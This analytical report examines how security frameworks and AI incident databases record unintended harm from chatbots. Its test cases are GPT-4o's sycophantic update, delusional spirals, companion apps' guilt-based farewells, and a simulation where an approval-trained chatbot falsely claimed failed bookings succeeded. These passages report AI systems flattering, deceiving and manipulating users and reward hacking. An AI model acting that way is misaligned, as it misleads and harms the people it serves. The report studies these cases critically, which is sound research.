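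Checking for the signs of a bot network would make this mistake more likely. On Telegram, the original investigators looked for accounts that commented unusually often, kept regular hours, repeated themselves and acted together across channels. A popular assistant writes constantly and uses similar phrases with millions of people, because they are all talking to the same model. By those measures, it would look like a very large influence operation.

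The EEAS says that procedures, the particular combinations of techniques an actor uses, can "indicate intent". This is usually a fair inference. People don't invent a journalist, trick politicians into interviews and dub the recordings into another language by accident. Each step takes effort, and the steps make sense only as parts of a plan.

That inference is weaker for a trained model, because training can produce an elaborate pattern of behavior that nobody planned. An analyst would reasonably see a scheme if a human operator had singled out susceptible users and lied about failed bookings, as the chatbot in the simulation did. Reading more of the chatbot's messages would not reveal the cause, because the best evidence was in the training records.

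The statistical part of the method may be more useful for assistants than the DISARM codes. Tseng and colleagues compared manipulators with ordinary accounts, and an assistant's maker could compare a new model with an earlier version. Before releasing the April update, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same questions, written a rule for spotting flattery and calculated the odds ratio. A high ratio would have shown that the update made flattery more common, without anyone having to decide who intended it.

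## Security schemes that allow for accidents or for harm to the mind

Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS and DISARM, security schemes meant to cover every kind of loss have to include those that no attacker caused, since power cuts and employees' mistakes also take computers offline. Other schemes assume an attacker but aim to protect a person's judgement rather than a computer. To record what a flattering assistant does to its users, a scheme has to cover harm without an attacker and treat judgement as something to protect, and most schemes do only one of these.

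### Accidents in a risk assessment

American government agencies use NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* to work out what could go wrong with their computer systems and how much it would matter. NIST, the US standards agency, published the current edition in 2012. It recognises four types of threat source:

- Adversarial sources are people who attack a system, online or physically.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes, including by failing to do something.
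- Structural sources are failures of equipment, software or other resources that the organisation controls.
- Environmental sources are disasters and failures outside its control.

Several of these sources can cause the same event. NIST gives the example of a server that can go offline because of an attack, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

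An assessor considers intent only for the adversarial type, where the likelihood of an attack depends on what the adversary wants, what they can do and whom they target. For the other types, the assessor relies on past records and other data. A threat without a motive therefore doesn't automatically score zero, whereas it did under the flawed multiplication formula that Guru and colleagues replaced.

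The assessor estimates how likely an event is and how likely it is to do harm if it happens, then combines the two. NIST leaves the formula open, but the simplest choice is to multiply. Suppose one in five of a company's updates makes its assistant flatter users more, and half of those updates harm somebody. Then one update in ten does harm in this way. The assessor can calculate this without deciding whether anyone intended the harm.

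The NIST guide also covers facts that ATT&CK leaves out. It includes weaknesses in how an organisation is run, such as poor internal communication, and OpenAI's decision to trust its metrics over its testers would fit that category. An assessor can also describe a "threat scenario", a series of events over time, which would suit a delusional spiral better than judging each message separately.

NIST's definition of a threat doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source, but the GPT-4o update still doesn't meet it because of what was harmed. Under the definition, a threat does its damage through an information system, by unauthorised access to information, by destroying, disclosing or modifying it, or by denying service. OpenAI authorised the update, the service stayed up and no data leaked. NIST counts harm to individuals only when it follows from one of these failures, as when a hospital loses its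 records and a patient gets the wrong treatment.

If a disgruntled engineer had instead secretly increased the weight of user ratings in training, the guide would cover it as an unauthorised modification, even though users would have received the same flattery.

The delusional spirals, the companion apps' farewells and the training on simulated approval all fail for the same reason as the update. An assessor could still use the last of these as evidence of how easily training on feedback goes wrong.

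### Mistakes in breach records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 past security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, whereas NIST's guide covers events that might happen. Verizon uses VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) to combine records from almost a hundred contributors. VERIS describes an incident by who caused it (actors), what they did (actions), what they affected (assets) and how it was affected (attributes).

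A "threat actor" in VERIS need not intend harm. Verizon's examples include an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat pocket, and its external actors include "Mother Nature" and random chance. Error is one of seven categories of action, which also include hacking and malware. Miscellaneous Errors account for 8% of the breaches in the 2026 report, down from 25% two years earlier.

VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines an error as anything that somebody does, or fails to do, incorrectly or inadvertently. This includes programming bugs and malfunctions, but not deliberate choices that later prove unwise. The GPT-4o update is therefore hard to classify by its cause, as well as by what it harmed. The weakened reward signal looks like an error, but OpenAI launched the update on purpose, despite its testers' doubts. The missing sycophancy test is probably not an error either, since VERIS also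 excludes things left undone "by default".

For mistakes that do count, VERIS records why they happened, with options that include carelessness and inadequate processes. ATT&CK has no equivalent. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE, matched VERIS categories to ATT&CK techniques, it left out the Error category because ATT&CK doesn't cover unintentional actions.

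Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. This definition may cover the update, although on a quick reading it seems as narrow as NIST's, which excludes it. VERIS's *Security Attributes* pairs each of these properties with another one. Integrity is paired with authenticity, which includes whether an asset "conforms to intent", and availability with utility, or fitness for a purpose. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, so the April version of GPT-4o arguably lacked both authenticity and utility.

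This is probably the best case for entering the update in VERIS, but the resulting record is strange because it lists GPT-4o as the damaged asset. An analyst could try to add the users, because VERIS can list people among the affected assets and treats altered human behaviour as a loss of integrity. These options suit cases in which an employee falls for a phishing email and the victim is the employer. Verizon excludes fraud against individuals from its analysis, so its data omit people who lose their savings to a con artist. There is even less reason for the data to include people who lose their savings by following a chatbot's advice.

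The delusional spirals could be recorded in VERIS under the same strained reading. The simulation was a planned experiment that worked as intended, so it isn't an incident.

Unlike ATT&CK, VERIS would let an analyst record a companion app's manipulative farewell without guessing whether a developer had ordered it. Nearly all of its required fields accept "Unknown", and the simplest valid record has an unknown actor, action, asset and attribute. But the analyst would still have to call the farewell a security incident, even though a message begging the user to stay doesn't compromise any information.

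### Lists written for AI systems

In November 2026, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that is open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. None of the four test cases fits, because none has an attacker. Because it covers only attacks, the draft leaves out the accidental, structural and environmental threat sources that NIST listed in 2012.

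OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for products built on language models. Several entries in the 2025 edition concern attacks, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. The ninth, Misinformation, covers false or misleading output that looks credible, as well as overreliance, where users trust the output without checking it. In one of its scenarios, which involves no attacker, a company offers a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit.

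An analyst could easily enter some of the test cases here. GPT-4o misled users by praising bad plans, and some users presumably relied on the praise. In the chat logs, the chatbots claimed to be sentient and encouraged people to believe in impossible inventions. The chatbot in the simulation claimed that it had made bookings when the bookings had failed. The farewells fit less well, because they need not contain anything false.

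Overreliance also doesn't fully explain what went wrong. The term implies that the user should have checked the answer, but people are least likely to check an answer they were hoping for. Checking facts would catch a wrong dose of medicine but wouldn't do much for someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot.

Cisco, which makes networking and security products, tried to cover both attacks and harmful content in one scheme. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and loss of integrity, while also keeping people accountable for them. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. All four test cases plausibly fall short of that safety standard, which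 doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

The framework has two parts. The part on technical threats resembles ATT&CK and has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The objectives are the attacker's goals, so an analyst who tried to enter the GPT-4o update would find no objective that fits. For example, one objective is Goal Hijacking, which an attacker can achieve by typing instructions that override the developer's. GPT-4o's training did pull the model away from what OpenAI wanted, but no attacker caused this.

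The other part lists 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or an AI system might produce. It applies even without an attacker, because a harmful message is harmful whoever caused it. A list of content works well when the harm is visible in the words, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm. It works badly for flattery, because "Your plan is brilliant" is harmless if the plan is good, and a reviewer who sees only the message can't tell whether it is.

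Chang and colleagues join the two parts mainly because attackers combine them, for example by getting past a content filter while stealing training data. They also cover a system's whole life, from data collection to incident response. That could include a fault that began in training, but their example of a training-stage risk is data poisoning, which is an attack.

They rate both ATLAS and OWASP as having no coverage of content safety. This seems harsh on OWASP, which has a Misinformation entry, and a little harsh on ATLAS, which has entries for harm to users and society.

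| Scheme | GPT-4o update | Training on simulated approval | Delusional spirals | Companion farewells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2012 guide | No, OpenAI authorised it | No, but useful evidence | No | No |
| VERIS | Barely, with the model as the damaged asset | No | Barely, for the same reason | No |
| Hamin | No | No | No | No |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Yes, where the praise was misleading | The false booking claims, as evidence | Yes, where the chatbot said false things | Mostly not |
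| Chang and colleagues | Hard to spot from the content | The harmful advice, as evidence | Probably the encouragement of self-harm | Hard to spot from the content |

### A catalogue of weaknesses in the mind

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy applies ideas from hacking to anything that processes information, including people, animals and AI systems. It has three kinds of entry: vulnerabilities, exploits and techniques. Its guide compares a vulnerability to a threaded hole, an exploit to the bolt that fits it, and a technique to the wrench that turns the bolt.

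The taxonomy's guide calls vulnerabilities "potentialities for misuse", so they aren't necessarily defects. It gives the example of people's urge to return favours. Society depends on that urge, but a salesperson can exploit it by giving a customer a small gift. Another well-known way to exploit it is to make a large request that the other person will refuse, then a smaller one that looks like a concession they ought to return.

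The companion apps' most effective farewell message fits this pattern well. The vulnerability is curiosity, the exploit is to hint at something unsaid, and the technique is the message that mentions one more thing. For GPT-4o, the vulnerability would be the wish for approval and the exploit would be praise. These two entries describe how flattery works on a person, which no field in ATT&CK does, and neither depends on motive. The technique is harder to fill in, because it requires someone to use the exploit and nobody was using praise that way.

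The guide defines a threat actor as anyone who isn't completely transparent about their intentions. This is extremely broad, since it includes a person planning a surprise party, but it does suit some companion apps. A company that wants its users to stay because that earns it money, and doesn't tell them so, is a threat actor even if it means them no harm. The definition is less helpful for GPT-4o, because there is no evidence that OpenAI was hiding a wish to flatter people, and it isn't clear that the model had intentions to disclose.

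Other fields are a poor match for a mass-market product. Each entry's scale runs from one attacker and one target to a state pursuing strategic goals, but ChatGPT has one-on-one conversations with hundreds of millions of people. Each entry also has a maturity level. "Proof-of-Concept" would suit the simulated training, while "Observed in the Wild" covers events outside the laboratory, which, according to the guide, would mostly become known through crimes.

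*CATv.2.0*, a draft of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's next version, comes closer to covering harm without an attacker. It warns that digital twins, which are AI copies of particular people, could exploit their closeness to someone. Their actions might not be malicious but simply "misaligned with the goals of the individual, the company, or society". That phrase could also fairly describe GPT-4o's behavior in April 2025.

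The draft sorts attacks into four layers. Structure covers the brain or the hardware, Cognitive covers how a person or system interprets information, Network covers trust between people or systems, and Policy covers formal rules. The Policy layer includes reward hacking, in which an AI system earns points in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. An analyst could put the cause of the GPT-4o problem under Policy and its effect on users under Network, where the draft discusses misplaced trust. Few security schemes have a place for both the cause and the effect.

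The draft also defines the cognitive attack surface as all the ways somebody's information processing can be manipulated "without informed consent". Consent is a better test than malice for these cases, because one doesn't need to know why an assistant did something to ask whether the user agreed to it. But nearly all the draft's examples involve someone exploiting a weakness, and its title still uses the word "attack".

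### Adding trust and autonomy to the security triad

Security specialists often summarise what they protect as confidentiality, integrity and availability, or CIA. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy. Trust means justified confidence in an AI system's claims despite adversarial manipulation. Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use AI.

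The definition of autonomy doesn't mention an adversary, so it could cover the GPT-4o update, the spirals and perhaps the farewells. But Aydin writes about attackers who corrupt an AI system's reasoning through legitimate inputs, and he leaves ordinary misbehaviour mostly to AI safety. His seven categories of vulnerability describe weaknesses in the machine, such as inventing citations or adopting false claims from its context. A person's judgement suffers only when they rely on the corrupted answer.

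Aydin scores each vulnerability in two steps:

raw score = attack success rate × impact × variation between models

risk = 10 × (raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

For invented citations, the attack success rate was 0.931, the impact was 1 and the variation was 1.019, which multiply to a raw score of 0.949. On a scale set by the lowest and highest raw scores among the seven vulnerabilities, 0.234 and 0.999, the risk is about 9.3 out of 10. A defence lowers the risk in proportion to how many attacks it stops, and raises it if it makes attacks more successful.

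The figures come from 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures. Each vulnerability had a baseline condition with normal inputs, an attack condition, and a condition with both an attack and a defence. The most useful finding is that defences can backfire. Prompts that told a model to verify its sources had no effect at best and increased errors by 135% at worst, while a defence against emotional framing cut successful attacks by as much as 96%. Aydin's abstract presents these two figures as the range for "identical defenses", but they come from different vulnerabilities.

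The scores themselves are hard to rely on, for several reasons:

- Impact is set to 1 for every vulnerability, so the scores don't reflect how much harm an attack does. A ruined reference list counts as much as a ruined life.
- The second step always gives the lowest-scoring vulnerability a risk of zero. That was identity confusion, in which the model adopts a role it shouldn't, and the attack still worked in about 22% of trials in the median case.
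- Average drift in the model's opinions over a conversation was near zero, yet the vulnerability that involves such drift has an attack success rate of 87%. Different ways of scoring the same runs can presumably explain this, but a reader who wants to know whether long conversations are dangerous gets two different answers.
- The evidence comes from Aydin's own earlier studies, and he is the sole author of this one.

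In a study of 151 people, participants' security decisions improved by 7.87 percentage points after a three-minute lesson on thinking first and verifying AI output. This is encouraging for training designers, but it provides little evidence about the new categories. It doesn't show that AI systems reduce people's autonomy, or that two analysts would agree on when this had happened.

The method also handles unintended harm poorly, because its risk score uses the success rate under attack and ignores the baseline condition, where the model received normal inputs. For a benign product, the baseline is the condition that matters. An assistant that flattered everyone unprompted would have no attack success rate to enter in the score. Aydin's trials also lasted only minutes to hours, and he acknowledges that manipulation over days or weeks might differ.

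Some of his advice would work even without an attacker. He recommends interfaces that make people pause and confirm before they act on an AI system's answer. A pause before someone moves their savings is useful whether a criminal or the system's reward signal caused the bad advice.

### Control compared with what?

In AI safety discussions in 2026, cognitive security has come to mean people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. This broader idea doesn't require an attacker. It covers fraud and blackmail, but also conversations that lead someone to lose touch with reality. The delusional spirals are therefore a central case, and the other two cases with real users may also qualify. The simulation involved no people whose control could suffer, but it shows how a threat to that control could develop.

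The obvious objection is that people never had full control over their beliefs and actions. Parents, friends, teachers and advertisements also influence them, and much of that influence is good. If any outside influence counted as a breach of cognitive security, being persuaded by a good argument would count too. An analyst cannot say that an assistant has reduced someone's control without knowing how much control the person would otherwise have had.

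Carroll and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to define harm, and rejected the person's earlier state as the baseline. One alternative is to ask whether people know about and consent to material designed to change their beliefs. That works for advertising and propaganda, but it depends on intent, and nobody designed GPT-4o's flattery to change anyone's beliefs. Consent would have to cover the influence whether or not anyone intended it, and people can't easily consent to a tendency that the company hasn't noticed yet.

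Researchers could also compare users with similar people who don't use the product. The economists Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow did this for Facebook by paying a random group of users to stop using it and measuring the effect on their well-being. A similar study of chatbots would be useful, but it may become harder to run as fewer people are willing to go without AI.

Averages could hide the worst cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, and that a chatbot lowers their well-being by five points on a ten-point scale and affects no one else. The average would fall by only 0.1 points, which a study could easily miss, even though one user in fifty was seriously harmed. Researchers would need to look for susceptible users separately, and they can't ethically assign someone to a chatbot that they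 expect to cause delusions.

Simulated users avoid that problem and allow a direct comparison between models, since each model can talk to the same simulated users. The baseline is then an earlier version or a rival product, which is less ambitious than a world without AI but much easier to test. Some people worry that a good simulation of how AI affects the mind would also teach companies how to manipulate it. This worry is reasonable for long-term effects, but a company with millions of real users can already test short-term effects on them.

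## How AI incident taxonomies record unintended harm

AI incident databases cover harms involving AI systems, whether or not there was an attacker. Most security schemes require an attacker, which excludes the test cases. Recording how the harm came about is still difficult, especially when the damage is to someone's judgement.

### The AI Incident Database

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can add a case before a court or a scientist has established what happened.

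Anyone can submit a report to the database, usually a news article, and human editors group the reports about one event under a numbered incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

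The database hosts several taxonomies, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The two that matter most for unintended harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and from MIT.

### CSET's four elements

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, define AI harm by four elements, all of which must be present:

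1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, that experienced
2. harm, or a reasonable chance of harm, that an analyst can
3. directly link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

None of these requires intent. CSET has a separate field for whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do harm and, if so, whether the resulting harm was the one they planned. For the GPT-4o update, the answer in this field is no.

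A direct link means that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, even if the system was not the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase count the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. They exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless train hit a wall, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check.

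CSET divides harm into two types. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, is material, so other people can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, which includes psychological harm, usually can't be observed directly, and CSET's annotators often disagreed about whether it had occurred. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was unclear whether the disappointed fans or the referee had suffered harm.

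Hoffmann and Frase therefore limited the intangible harms that annotators record for the AI Incident Database to harmful content (such as misinformation), unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They recognise psychological harm as relevant but leave it to possible future editions. As a result, a delusion that lasts for months has no category of its own, although a scraped elbow counts as an injury. An annotator could record some of the chatbot's messages as harmful content, since that category includes the promotion of self-harm, but this would describe the messages and not what happened to the person.

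The rules about victims also depend on the type of harm. For tangible harm, the AI Incident Database requires a specific entity that someone could in principle identify. For intangible harm, a describable group is enough, and the database gives "Twitter users" as an example. The users of the April version of GPT-4o would be such a group. A user who lost their savings after following its advice would qualify as a specific victim even if no journalist ever learned their name, but an annotator working from news reports would not know about the loss unless a report mentioned it.

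According to CSET, its annotators classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. All four test cases became public later, so the annotators never classified them.

### MIT's entity, intent and timing

The MIT scheme began as a taxonomy of AI risks, which its developers compiled from earlier lists, and a language model now applies it to incidents. It describes the cause with three fields. The AI Incident Database gives these counts:

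| Field | What it records | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | When the risk arose | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The counts cover 988 incidents. They are undated but presumably older than the MIT data exported on 10 June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents and is used in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

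The share of incidents classed as intentional has since risen, from 42% in the older counts to 51% in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Reports of deepfakes and scams have clearly grown, but this is weak evidence that assistants have become less likely to harm their own users.

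MIT also places each incident in one of seven domains. Human-computer interaction suits the test cases best. Its two subdomains are "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence, and "loss of human agency and autonomy".

The older counts show only the five largest domains, and human-computer interaction isn't among them, but subtraction gives an upper limit:

988 − (283 + 261 + 219 + 109 + 76) = 40

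At most 40 incidents, or 4%, can therefore fall under human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm combined. Giudici and colleagues give exact counts for the June 2026 data. Of 1,498 incidents, 42 (2.8%) fall under human-computer interaction, and malicious actors account for 567.

Chatbots may have damaged the minds or relationships of more than 42 people, because one incident can involve many people and the scheme allows only one main domain for each incident. An incident in which a chatbot encourages self-harm could easily fall under "exposure to toxic content", and one in which a chatbot supports a delusion could fall under "false or misleading information". The overreliance subdomain, however, also includes people who trust an AI system too much in a medical emergency, which may involve no manipulation.

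GPT-4o's flattery could reasonably be classified under two subdomains. The overreliance subdomain covers users who trust an AI system or treat it as human. Another covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users, and lists reward hacking as a possible cause. An analyst who has to choose one would record either what the user did or how training affected the model, but not both.

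### One value for crashes and flattery

An analyst would presumably mark both the Uber crash and the flattery by OpenAI's model as "unintentional", but they are very different problems.

The car failed at a task its makers wanted it to do well. A better model would have recognised the pedestrian sooner, so progress towards the makers' goal should make such crashes rarer. Training had probably rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. More training on the same signals could have made the flattery worse, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, and a more capable model might flatter more convincingly. Because "unintentional" covers both a missing skill and a badly chosen reward, someone trying to prevent the next case can't tell from the label which one to look for.

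MIT's other two fields don't fill the gap. Under MIT's definitions, a human is the cause if somebody chose poor training data, and the AI is the cause if it generated harmful content. In the GPT-4o case, people chose the reward signals and the model produced the flattery, so either answer is defensible. Timing is also ambiguous, because OpenAI changed the training before the release and users encountered the result afterwards. In practice, 97% of incidents are marked as arising after deployment. That may be when the harm appears, but the label doesn't record any part that training played.

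"Unintentional" also covers very different degrees of blame. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes intent as a spectrum from unforeseeable harm to deliberate harm. Developers who neglected to think about their product's effects fall between the two, as do developers who recklessly ignored harm that was easy to foresee. OpenAI's decision to trust its metrics over its testers belongs somewhere in this middle range.

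Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's decisions to place a case on this spectrum, so Hoffmann treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule is fair for a researcher sorting 200 incidents, but it means that "unintentional" can stand for "we don't know". It would class the companion apps' farewells as unintentional because outsiders haven't seen the companies' instructions to the model. MIT's value "other", for cases where the intent isn't clear, would be more accurate, but only 12 of the 988 incidents have it.

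Hoffmann's own scheme splits unintentional harm into three mechanisms, which is a real improvement:

- **AI failures:** the system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased.
- **Failures of human oversight:** a person and a machine working together fail to prevent the harm.
- **Integration harm:** the harm is an unintended consequence of using the system in a particular setting.

The Uber crash is an AI failure, perhaps with a failure of oversight as well. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify. Calling it a malfunction implies that the training didn't work, but the model may have learned exactly what the combined rewards favoured. Integration harm fits a little better because nothing has to break, but that category covers harm caused by the setting, and OpenAI released the same flattering model to everyone. The list needs an additional mechanism for behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

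### Severity ratings from a language model

MIT's classifier began as a project by Simon Mylius, who wanted a method that could keep up with a growing number of incidents and reclassify old ones when the taxonomy changed. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains how it works. The tool calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident:

1. In the first call, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the domain, subdomain, entity, intent and timing.
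2. In the second call, the model rates how severe each harm was. It sees only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings.

The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, which lets people trace its mistakes.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on CSET's work and cover physical harm, four kinds of material or financial damage, and five intangible harms such as loss of privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

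With these additions, the tracker comes closer than CSET's version to covering cognitive harm. Psychological harm fits the distress in the delusional spirals, and epistemic harm should fit the false beliefs. However, both categories still describe outcomes. It is wrong for a companion app to use guilt to keep somebody talking for another minute, but the result would probably count as negligible on a severity scale.

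MIT also gives that rating, "negligible", when the reports mention no harm of that type. If a journalist writes about a user's financial loss and never asks about their state of mind, MIT will rate the psychological harm as negligible, just as it would if the user really had been fine.

The new categories also take time to reach other people's research. Giudici and colleagues analysed June 2026 data that had severity ratings for only ten types of harm, and psychological harm was not among them. Their method finds categories in which severity is unusually concentrated, to guide closer study. They found the most concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm. Without severity ratings, the method could not have identified psychological harm, however severe the cases were.

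It isn't clear how far to trust the ratings. In Mylius's early spot-checks, the classifier's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers to count. Psychological harm seems to depend on wording. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article on this. But its *How is AI harming us?* still warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

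Even if the better result holds up, matching experts is weak evidence of reliability wherever experts disagree. CSET dropped psychological harm from its fields partly because it was so hard to judge consistently. A classifier that matches two experts may be very reliable on deaths and broken bones but not on delusions, and a single agreement figure for all 13 categories would hide that difference.

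### "Directly linked" and "indirectly leads to"

The OECD's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so it requires a looser causal connection than CSET's. It limits the kinds of harm that count, though. The list that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers health, rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities and the environment. Psychosis counts as harm to health, but a loss of independent judgement might not count until it causes illness or financial loss.

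The OECD also runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and other material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, far more than in the AI Incident Database.

The monitor's machine-written explanations show how it applies the OECD's wording. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* covers reports by psychiatrists, including Keith Sakata of the University of California, San Francisco, of at least 12 people hospitalized and one death. The explanation calls the AI's role "indirect but pivotal" because the chatbots validated delusions and contributed to isolation, which is enough for the monitor to classify the case as an incident.

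CSET's test is harder to pass. An analyst would have to conclude that these people would not have fallen ill, or would have been less ill, if the chatbot had answered differently. Some of them might have had a psychotic episode anyway. The two tests are somewhat closer than they sound, because the field that annotators fill in on the AI Incident Database is less strict than Hoffmann and Frase's definition. Annotators record whether the harm "may not" have occurred if the technology had acted differently, and they can choose "maybe" when the link is unclear.

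The OECD's classifier never has to decide whether an AI system caused harm directly or indirectly, because either qualifies. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* combines press coverage from December 2025, including many outlets' versions of the same *Wall Street Journal* story. The classifier gave these articles the same label, but its explanation for some was that chatbots directly led to the harm, and for others that they did so "directly or indirectly".

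The monitor can also present an allegation as a finding. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers seven lawsuits in California. The summary presents the claims as allegations, but the explanation describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked" to several suicides. The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads the labels may never see the warning.

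The OECD's wording is better for finding cases of gradual influence, because it lets analysts keep cases with more than one cause. CSET's is better for a count that has to convince sceptical readers. The GPT-4o update could reasonably be included under the OECD's wording and excluded under CSET's.

### Entering the test cases

The table shows how the four cases would most likely fare if an analyst applied each scheme's definitions by hand.

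| Test case | CSET | MIT | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Misleading content that affected ChatGPT users as a group | Overreliance, or AI pursuing its own goals; unintentional | Incident if it led to illness or death, otherwise a hazard |
| Training on simulated approval | A controlled test by researchers, with no victim | AI pursuing its own goals; before deployment | Hazard at most |
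| Delusional spirals | The suicide as physical harm, if the link is clear; the rest as harmful content | Overreliance; unintentional | Incident, as harm to health |
| Companion apps' farewells | No suitable category of harm | Loss of autonomy; intent "other" | Possibly a hazard |

Unlike ATT&CK, every scheme has something to record for the GPT-4o update, but not much. The label "unintentional" covers OpenAI's statement that the updated model behaved "in ways that were not intended", but nothing else in the company's account. The causes could go only in a free-text description, as in ATT&CK.

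The OECD's monitor mentions the update when describing its alleged consequences. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025), a ChatGPT update led to mental health crises, hospital stays and three confirmed deaths. This claim is much stronger than anything in OpenAI's account, and an AI model generated it from a news article. The entry also leaves out everyone who was misled by the update but not hospitalized.

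The schemes rightly separate the simulation from real harm. CSET has a field for tests by researchers under controlled conditions, and it also accepts "harm issues", which are problems that could reasonably cause harm later. Its example is a self-driving car that detects its surroundings poorly in snow. The simulation is a similar warning about training on approval. MIT's intent field is hard to apply to the simulation, because Williams and colleagues were looking for manipulation and so partly expected it, while the chatbot was trained only to get a high rating.

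The delusional spirals fit best, mainly because some ended in events that people outside the conversation could verify. But CSET requires a date for each incident, and uses the earliest if there are several occurrences. For a spiral, this might be the date of the first conversation, before anything had gone wrong. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the 19 participants' cases as 19 incidents or one.

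The farewells, in which an app tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, fit these taxonomies worst. Nobody fell ill, lost money or appeared in a newspaper as a victim, and the harm was in the method the app used. MIT's subdomain for loss of autonomy is the only category that covers this harm, but its description focuses on people who delegate important decisions to AI or become mentally enfeebled. Being pressed to stay in an app is much less serious, at least the first time it happens.

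### Incident 1253

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. A *WIRED* report in the AI Incident Database gives three figures:

- 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

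OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that the groups could overlap.

If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares correspond to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The total is between 1.2 million and nearly 3 million, depending on how much the groups overlap.

The AI Incident Database uses a single entry, *Incident 1253*, for "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions". The entry names OpenAI as the deployer and lists six overlapping groups of victims, including "ChatGPT users", "Chatbot users" and "Emotionally vulnerable individuals". The MIT classifier labels the incident as overreliance and unsafe use, caused unintentionally by AI after deployment.

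The description refers to "hundreds of thousands" of users with signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. That figure fits the first of OpenAI's three estimates, but the other two are each over a million, based on 800 million users.

More seriously, OpenAI's estimates count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Somebody with suicidal thoughts may open ChatGPT because they have nobody else to talk to, and the answer may help. The same record also includes press reports of users who were hospitalized, got divorced or died after long conversations, and whose families blame the chatbot. Nobody knows how many of the people in OpenAI's estimates had outcomes like these.

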